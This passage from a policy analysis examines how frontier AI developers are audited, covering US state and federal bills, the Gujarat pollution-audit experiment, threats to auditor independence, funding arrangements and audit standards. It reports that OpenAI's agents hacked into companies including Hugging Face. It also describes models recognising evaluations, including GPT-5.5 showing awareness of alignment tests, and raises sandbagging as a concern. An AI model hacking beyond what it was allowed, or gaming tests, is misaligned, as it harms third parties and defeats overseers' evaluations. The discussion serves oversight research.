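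New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar history to SB 53. Early drafts required an annual third-party audit, but legislators dropped the requirement. Like SB 53, the act makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators and bans misleading statements.

### Illinois and the federal proposal

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which resembles California's SB 53 but also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and by 1 July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

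Under SB 315, auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people who did the audit, describe the methods and information they used, and disclose any conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs the report, which puts that person's reputation at stake.

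Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weaker protection than avoiding one, but it would help the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, who can see the full report. Everyone else gets a "high-level summary" of the findings on the developer's website. If the developer writes that summary, it can choose which findings to emphasise, much as HireVue did, although those officials could compare it with the full report.

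SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In an audit of company accounts, an American accountant would take "generally accepted auditing standards" to require reasonable assurance, the highest level accountants give. No AI audit standards are generally accepted yet, so the phrase could either require the same level of assurance for AI audits or mean whatever AI auditors are doing at the time. An auditor with a tight budget will prefer the second reading.

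Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act* (2026) as a discussion draft in June. It would require every large frontier developer to retain an "independent verification organization" (IVO) twice a year, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs. California uses the same term, but its IVOs are optional, so a company that advertised an "IVO assessment" could leave readers unsure which scheme it meant.

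The federal draft would also have IVOs go beyond compliance and assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Developers would have to give them unredacted documents and access to staff. Assessing adequacy is harder than checking whether controls operate as intended, but it is more useful because an IVO could find that a filter works as designed but the design is poor.

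The federal centre would set the qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It could suspend or revoke a licence and refer problems to the Attorney General. However, it would publish findings only in aggregate. Readers might learn that several developers had weak monitoring but not which ones, so the findings would not help a customer choose between two models.

The table compares these instruments. Unlike the Digital Services Act, none of them clearly names a level of assurance.

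| Instrument | Is an outsider required? | Is independence defined? | Is an assurance level named? | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | In outline, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | No duty to publish audit findings |
| California AB 1405 | No, but covered audits need a registered auditor from 2029 | Yes | No, though accountants follow their own standards | No, it goes to the client |
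| White House accord | Pledged, but not legally required | No | No | It goes to a board committee |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The listed qualifications do not cover financial ties | No | Partly, with a fuller version for the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not | Yes, for notified bodies | No, though the CE mark shows whether one took part | No |
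| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | The developer publishes its own account |
| Illinois SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Yes, every year | Auditors must disclose conflicts | Not directly, but it cites generally accepted auditing standards | A high-level summary |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre would define it | Left to the centre's standards of practice | Aggregate findings only |

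## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most rules on AI audits let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. California's SB 813, for example, allows an auditor to take market-rate fees from the company it assesses. Some of the best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

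### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and report the readings.

As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the auditors, the factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they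 reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
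- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without attracting attention.

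Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories that had neither chosen nor paid them. The reform therefore changed how individual firms reported, in addition to any effect from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

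Factories under the new system also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The reductions probably depended on the regulator's willingness to punish offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the factories.

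Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they argue that each one depends on the others. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

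### Which parts could work for AI

A central body could assign AI auditors and pay them a fixed fee without any new science, but finding enough auditors would be harder. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms audited the factories in the study, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, and many are specialists, so a random draw might assign a team of biologists to test whether a model deceives its users. The body could draw at random within each speciality, but some specialities might have only one or two teams.

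Re-checks would work for some AI claims, such as the claim that a filter blocks 95% of hazardous requests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's requests on the same version of the system and compare the block rates. It could also relabel a sample of requests to check whether it agreed on which were hazardous. If an auditor invented results on ten separate occasions, and each had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was re-checked.

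Nobody can re-measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. If an auditor puts the risk for the coming year at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 20, there is still a 95% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe and the auditor appears to have been right. Paying auditors for accuracy can't work when errors take so long to show. Paying only for accuracy on the parts of an audit that others can re-measure might tempt auditors to neglect the rest.

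Both factories and AI models can behave differently during a test. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day. The re-checkers arrived unannounced, which made this harder. A model that recognises the first test as a test may also recognise the second, even if the developer has no warning.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason outsiders need to see more than the final version of a model just before its release. Apollo also argues that severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally before release, and that much depends on the company's procedures and monitoring. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but re-checking a released model can't reveal what happened inside the company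 months earlier.

The benefits for AI might also be smaller because auditors in Gujarat were making up data, and there is no comparable evidence against the leading AI evaluators. METR was willing to call part of Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate". AI evaluators are more likely to ask for less access than they need, soften a sentence, or not be invited because their last report was too harsh. Assignment by an outside body would help most with evaluators not being invited.

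### Five threats to independence

The international ethics code for accountants lists five kinds of threat to an auditor's judgement: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Accountants must reduce any such threat to an acceptable level or turn down the work. All five kinds apply to AI evaluators, including those that charge nothing.

A self-interest threat arises when an auditor stands to gain from a particular result. Fees are the obvious example. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

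For AI evaluators, access can matter as much as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs a cooperative relationship with a developer to see the developer's future models, and may therefore feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. Even a non-profit evaluator that refuses all payment has this problem, because it can't do much of its work without access. By contrast, an accountant who loses one client can usually look for another among the thousands of companies that need an audit.

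Self-review means judging one's own earlier work. If a consultancy helped a developer design its filter and then audited the block rate, any criticism of the filter would also be criticism of its own work. Evaluators who work inside a developer could end up in the same position. Someone who suggests a change to the company's monitoring in March should not decide in June whether the monitoring is good enough. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this by barring auditors from auditing a platform if they have recently sold it related services.

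Advocacy becomes a threat when an auditor promotes a client's position so strongly that its objectivity suffers, for instance by defending the filter in court on the developer's behalf. Critics of AI evaluators more often suspect a bias against developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. A developer could reasonably object to an auditor publicly committed to the view that its models were dangerous. That objection is weaker against METR, which has repeatedly agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

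Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation, have recurring names on their boards and close ties to both the AI industry and effective altruist charities. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight and used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

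A past job doesn't show that someone is biased, and a field this small could hardly function without people who have worked at the big developers. But psychological research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial, so good intentions may not be enough. Ties between evaluators are also a problem, because agreement between the team that did an audit and the team that re-checks it is less reassuring if they share donors and former colleagues.

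Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure on an auditor. When X replaced an auditor that had criticized it, the next auditor might have taken the change as a warning, whether or not X meant it as one. Pressure can also reach the people an auditor relies on for information. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised that possibility.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak had been involved in the investigation, and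 that Korbak was the technical contact for the outside researchers.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

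In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he believed OpenAI had really fired him for raising safety concerns. He had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang, however, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

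OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They gave no details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

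The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If that is the allegation, much depends on what OpenAI had authorised its staff to share. Neither side has published those rules, so outsiders can't settle the matter from what is public.

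The three dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious with evaluators, even if the company had good grounds for all of them. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An auditor who interviews frightened employees will learn less from them and may not realize that anything is missing.

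OpenAI also has secrets to protect, and an employee shouldn't decide alone which of them an evaluator may see. A written protocol could list what staff may share, name someone who can approve exceptions quickly, and forbid penalties for staff who follow it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees who talk to assessors need these protections at least as much as the assessors do.

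Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

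### Limits on fees, shares and job changes

AEF-1, a standard drawn up by AI evaluators, forbids fees that depend on the result, as do SB 813 and the Digital Services Act. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work.

Other professions limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, the threshold is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. They don't adopt either figure for AI, and suggest a higher one may be necessary because there are so few frontier developers.

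Five frontier developers signed the White House accord. A firm that audited all five for equal fees and did no other work would get 20% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to bring each one's share below 15%, and eleven to bring it below 10%.

A firm could also meet the threshold by earning money elsewhere. If it charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, it would need total annual fees of more than about $6.7 million to stay under 15%, or more than $10 million to stay under 10%. Big accounting and consulting firms could do this easily, while a small team of specialists would find it hard. But big firms are also more likely to have other services to sell to the developer. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

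Shares are a problem because many people with the right expertise used to work at a frontier developer and own part of it. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. An investment in an index fund that includes the developer is an indirect holding, and the proposal leaves detailed rules for such cases to later work.

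Disclosure is a weak remedy for a large holding. An engineer who discloses $500,000 in a developer's shares would still lose money if the audit went badly and the price fell. Selling isn't always possible either, since former employees of a private company may not find a buyer quickly. Shares in a rival developer would tempt an auditor to be too harsh, so auditors should disclose those as well.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long wait would rule out too many experts, they suggest that recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a former OpenAI engineer might explain how the company's logs work but leave others to decide whether the logs are adequate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could end up in charge in name only, with a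 subcontractor doing all the real work, and they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

These rules are worth having, but Gujarat's experience suggests they aren't enough on their own. Auditors there already had to rotate and could lose their certificates, yet they still filed false reports when the factories chose and paid them.

### Who else could choose and pay?

Developers still pay for some outside assessments directly. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work. According to CNBC, Anthropic explained that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

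**Donations** let an auditor work without charging a fee. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Donors may pay out the commitments over several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR is clearly much less short of money than it was. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and hiring may now limit its work more than funding does.

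METR could therefore survive financially without a developer's goodwill, but it would still lose its access. A donor who owns shares in a developer or has strong views about AI risk might influence an evaluator without asking for a particular result. Relying on several donors with different interests would be safer than relying on one. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

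Under one proposal, a pooled industry fund would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal's 2025 estimate of that contribution is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the smallest contribution would cover up to ten AAL-2 audits at the minimum estimated price of $1 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and rotate assessors after a set period.

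An assessor could then criticise one company without losing its next contract. The fund's managers would be more exposed to pressure. If five companies contributed equally, each would supply 20% of the budget, the same share as in the example of an audit firm with five clients. A company that disliked its assessments could threaten to withdraw, unless the law made it pay. The companies also share some interests, such as avoiding stricter regulation, and a fund they helped design might be slow to support assessors who threatened those interests.

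The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opted in. This resembles the Gujarat reform, since companies would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The federation prefers private auditors under government oversight partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less able to act as neutral experts.

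The weakness is that companies could stay out. Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, yet about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalty. The new system did not clearly change the share that reported. A voluntary clearinghouse would probably miss more companies, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to stay out.

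**Government assignment** would close that gap. A regulator could choose the auditor, guarantee access by law and pay from a compulsory levy, so that a developer could not reward a lenient auditor or shut out a harsh one. But a government could choose lenient auditors to help its national companies win a technological race, or a harsh one for a company it had quarrelled with. Random selection from an accredited list would limit this, provided the list was long enough.

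Licensing auditors is a weaker measure than assigning them to developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep AI companies happy. Licensed auditors are a key provision of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fathom helped draft and Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Auditors could lose their licences for being too lenient, but if developers can choose among the licensed firms, those firms still have a reason to compete on leniency.

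| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What could still bias the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | Fees, future work and access |
| Donations | The developer and evaluator agree to work together | Donors | Access and the donors' interests |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The industry's influence on the fund |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The risk that developers leave |
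| Government assignment | A regulator | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Political pressure |

Brundage and colleagues mention insurers as another possible source of funding, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This would suit ordinary harms, such as those from a faulty medical chatbot, but would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit and everyone else bears the rest. In January 2026 they thought there was too little evidence to recommend any one arrangement, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

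The Gujarat results support combining three measures: a body that developers can't leave assigns the auditor, the fee is high enough to pay for the work, and a second team re-checks any measurement it can repeat. Until such a body exists, an audit report should at least disclose who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the developer could have ended the work early.

### Internal audit departments

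Developers can also check themselves through an internal audit department, whose staff work for the company but not for the teams they examine. Internal auditors are there all year, know where the records are, and can see trade secrets without months of negotiation over access. They can discover that an engineer has loosened a filter the same week it happens, while an outside auditor might arrive after the model's release. They can also raise tentative concerns that nobody would put in a public report.

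ISAE 3000 lets an outside auditor use the work of a client's internal auditors on much the same terms as the work of an outside expert.

Companies sometimes call their internal auditors independent, and in a limited sense they are, because the head of the filter team can't tell them what to write. But the same company pays the auditors and the engineers, decides their promotions, and may have given both groups shares, which is why Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit as independent. Reporting to independent directors would protect the audit department from the chief executive, but its staff would still be employees with a stake in the company's success.

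Embedded evaluators fall between internal and external auditors. They learn some of what an employee knows about the company, but they may also develop an employee's loyalties after a year of working alongside its staff. Bak-Coleman compares them to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic pays for the Accenture staff it embeds.

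Internal auditors could also reduce the work needed for re-checks. Each quarter, an outside team could choose a random fifth of the internal auditors' tests, repeat them without warning, and publish how often the results differed. This would help readers judge how far to trust the audit department's work, although the department would still not be independent.

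## Attempts to write a lasting standard for AI audits

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid would need rules to work by. In accounting, one set of rules covers how companies draw up their accounts and gives auditors their criteria. Another covers how auditors gather evidence, stay independent and report. People working on AI have drafted plenty of rules for auditors but have made much less progress on what an AI system must achieve to pass.

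### What each standard fixes

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and disclosure, but does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. The conditions are most useful when evaluators negotiate with developers. A small evaluator can hardly refuse restrictive terms if the developer can find someone else to accept them, but it is in a stronger position to refuse if its competitors have committed to the same conditions.

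ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to manage AI. A press release from the certifier AARC-360, *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), lists risk, ethics, transparency and oversight among the subjects the standard covers. A company could carefully assess a very large risk, accept it, and still meet these requirements.

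ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for ISO 42001 certifiers, such as what their auditors must know. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, who in turn check companies. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, so certifiers were already working before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

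AIUC-1 is a standard for individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, launched it in 2025. Independent auditors review an agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts before issuing a certificate, according to Sensiba (2026). AIUC retests agents and updates the standard every quarter, and it recertifies agents every year.

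In October 2026, the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, announced a joint offering with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems.

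A SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance, the highest level accountants offer. It covers controls such as limits on who can log in to a server, and a company can have excellent controls while its AI agent gives customers bad advice. An AIUC-1 certificate covers the agent's behaviour but isn't an accountant's opinion at that level. A buyer who sees the two together might easily assume that the accountant's level of assurance applies to both, so the combined report needs to distinguish between them.

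AIUC also does several jobs that the ISO system gives to separate organisations. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. According to a guide on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, AIUC's team also looks for gaps in a client's safeguards and then helps the client fix them. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, because AIUC later tests agents that it helped to repair. AIUC does have a financial incentive to be strict, because it sells insurance and could lose money by certifying unsafe agents, but this applies only to agents it insures and only up to the policy limit.

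Other documents cover how evaluators test models and report results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim they are testing, exactly which system they tested, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked that the result was valid. It distinguishes measuring the most a model can do, comparing several models, and testing whether safeguards withstand attack.

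An evaluator who wants to compare models should test them all in the same way, but one who wants to know the most a model can do should use the best available harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Testing every model with a simple harness may be fair and still underestimate what the best one can do.

The size of the budget matters too. OpenAI cites hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who took the score at 10 million tokens as the model's limit would have underestimated the model.

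The playbook's advice on disclosure is good, but OpenAI is also giving instructions to the people who test its products. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense because many people will use the models through Codex, but evaluators should be free to choose their other tools. The playbook also doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the subject on which METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest.

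The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published a narrower guide in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains how to run existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, and compare the computer's marks with human judgements on a sample.

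The guidance excludes red-teaming, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in particular ways, and the interpretation of results. These make up a large part of any serious audit of a frontier developer. Because the guidance doesn't cover interpretation, an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether the final score was reassuring. The network may return to these topics later, and starting where ten governments could agree was sensible.

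Complying with a reporting standard also doesn't show that a model is safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, including how the results influenced their decisions. A developer could comply fully while reporting that its model is very good at helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

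The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids prescribing particular methods in its outline for a general standard on AI testing because the methods are changing so fast. Instead, the outline offers a framework to help companies design their own tests.

| Standard or guidance | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Conditions for independence, access and disclosure | Which tests to run and what result is acceptable |
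| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | How much risk the company may accept |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | Whether a particular model is safe |
| SOC 2 | Criteria for controls over information systems | Most of an AI agent's behaviour |
| AIUC-1 | Requirements and tests for AI agents | Risks from frontier models that no customer's agent reveals |
| OpenAI's playbook | What evaluators should disclose | Pass marks and tests for misalignment |
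| International Network's guidance | How to run automated tests | How to interpret the results |
| STREAM | What developers should report about chemical and biological tests | What level of capability is too dangerous |

AIUC-1 comes closest to giving buyers a pass or fail on an AI product, and its authors revise it every three months.

### The developers' case for using outsiders selectively

Frontier developers have been wary of committing to outside assessment of every model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". It considers outside assessors most valuable when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, when a developer is trying a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject requires specialist expertise that the developer lacks.

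The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to use outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can also apply their own methods, which may reveal problems the developer did not think to look for, or supply staff and expertise for the developer's own assessment.

The practical argument for being selective is strong, as few organisations can do this work. To repeat a test properly, an assessor needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing power. Some tests also depend on secrets that a developer can't safely share. If an assessor has only a month, it is better spent on a new model that may help someone make a weapon than on a small update to a translation tool.

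The weakness is that the developer judges how close a model is to danger. If the developer wrongly places a model far below a threshold, the model is unlikely to get the outside assessment it badly needs. A regulator could fix this cheaply by sending assessors each year to a few randomly chosen models that developers have rated low-risk.

Outsiders who fill gaps in a developer's team also provide no assurance. A biologist who designs a test for the developer is helping to produce the result, so someone else has to check it. The Forum makes this distinction clearly, but a system card that only lists "external experts" may not.

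The Forum's report says that outside assessment complements a developer's own safety work but cannot replace it. It also says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

### Why the content keeps changing

Standards are missing partly for lack of effort, but also because people don't agree on what "safe enough" means. Some of that disagreement is about values. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon may accept a risk of catastrophe that others would consider outrageous. An auditor has no special authority to decide between these views.

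Auditors can avoid some of this by reporting facts and letting others judge them. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an audit can succeed even if it shows that a company is insolvent. An AI auditor could similarly report that a filter blocks 91% of hazardous requests and let lawmakers decide whether that is acceptable, though the auditor would still need an agreed definition of "hazardous".

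An auditor also needs to know which errors are material. Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking exercises. The developer tests the model with a small token budget and reports 45%, but the auditor uses a larger budget and gets 52%. The error is clearly material because the higher score crosses the policy's threshold.

A score of 48% would have been harder to judge. It would be below the threshold, but the score rose with the budget, and a determined attacker might spend more than the auditor did. Auditors of company accounts often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and then use their judgement, but AI auditors have no similar starting point for a hacking score.

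**Tests also become too easy.** Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Its paper reported in early 2025 that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, which may explain some of the difference.

If a regulator had decided in January 2025 to require an AAL-2 audit for any model that scored above 10%, no model would have needed one. By November 2026, probably every frontier model would have needed one, including some that were far less capable than others. The rule would not have separated the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones in either year.

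A higher threshold would only have delayed the problem. The best score rose by 66.2 percentage points in about 22 months, an average of three points a month. At that rate, a threshold ten points above the best score would last a little over three months. ISO standards usually take about three years to write, and the same rate over that period would add 108 points, more than the whole scale.

The regulator could instead have used a relative rule, such as auditing the three highest-scoring models. This rule would keep selecting models however high scores rose, but it wouldn't measure whether any of them was safe. The exam also tests academic knowledge, which is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

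A model can score well on a test from memory if the questions appear in its training data. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. They argue that such access can spoil a test even if the developer never trains on the questions, because the developer may choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on the test.

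Keeping a test secret helps protect it but makes it harder for outsiders to check. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the limits of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. A standard that printed its questions in full would meet this aim at first, but developers could then train new models on the questions, which would make the test less reliable.

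**Models can recognise tests.** Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a scenario where high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But according to OpenAI's playbook, the model's reasoning in 52% of these samples showed at least moderate signs that it knew its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control version.

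GPT-5.5 would have met a standard that required models to pass this test. A reader who knew about the 52% figure would rightly be less reassured. Standards can require evaluators to look for and report such signs, but nobody knows how to use them to correct the score reliably.

AI systems and the ways people use them can change soon after an audit. Manheim and colleagues describe how ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image recognition and image generation in less than a year. In early 2023, people used a program called AutoGPT to make existing language models pursue plans with many steps. An auditor who had approved one of those models as a chatbot a few months earlier would probably not have tested its ability to do this.

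A model can become more dangerous without changing. If someone releases better software for designing proteins, a language model that helps people use it may pose a risk it did not pose the week before. An expiry date set in advance cannot account for such releases.

### Standing boards in place of fixed standards

Manheim and colleagues conclude that AI needs a permanent audit standards board more than it needs another standard. The board would keep revising the rules, answer questions about new cases, and say which older rules no longer apply. They argue that developers and auditors now face a mixture of academic proposals, company promises and national rules that nobody has the authority to reconcile.

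Their model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules for American company accounts. When companies invent a new kind of transaction, they can ask FASB how to record it. The American workplace safety regulator similarly issues letters explaining how its rules apply to new situations, so neither body has to foresee every case.

The board would also have auditors follow a model from data collection through training and release, because someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the final product. They would also examine how the company treats bad news, for instance by surveying staff and checking what happened after employees raised concerns.

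Manheim and colleagues propose that auditors report serious failures even if the company has since fixed them. Suppose an auditor finds that a filter misses hazardous requests in Portuguese, and the developer fixes it within a week. The published report should still mention the failure, because the developer's own tests missed it and may be missing others. The proposal even treats a company with no record of catching its own failures as suspicious.

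They prefer standards based on principles, but accept that some detailed rules will be necessary. A rule might require a developer to say whether it used a particular training method, while a principle would require it to explain how it made the model safe. The principle still applies when a better method comes into use, but it gives developers more room to be vague and auditors more room to disagree, as auditors have done under the EU's Digital Services Act.

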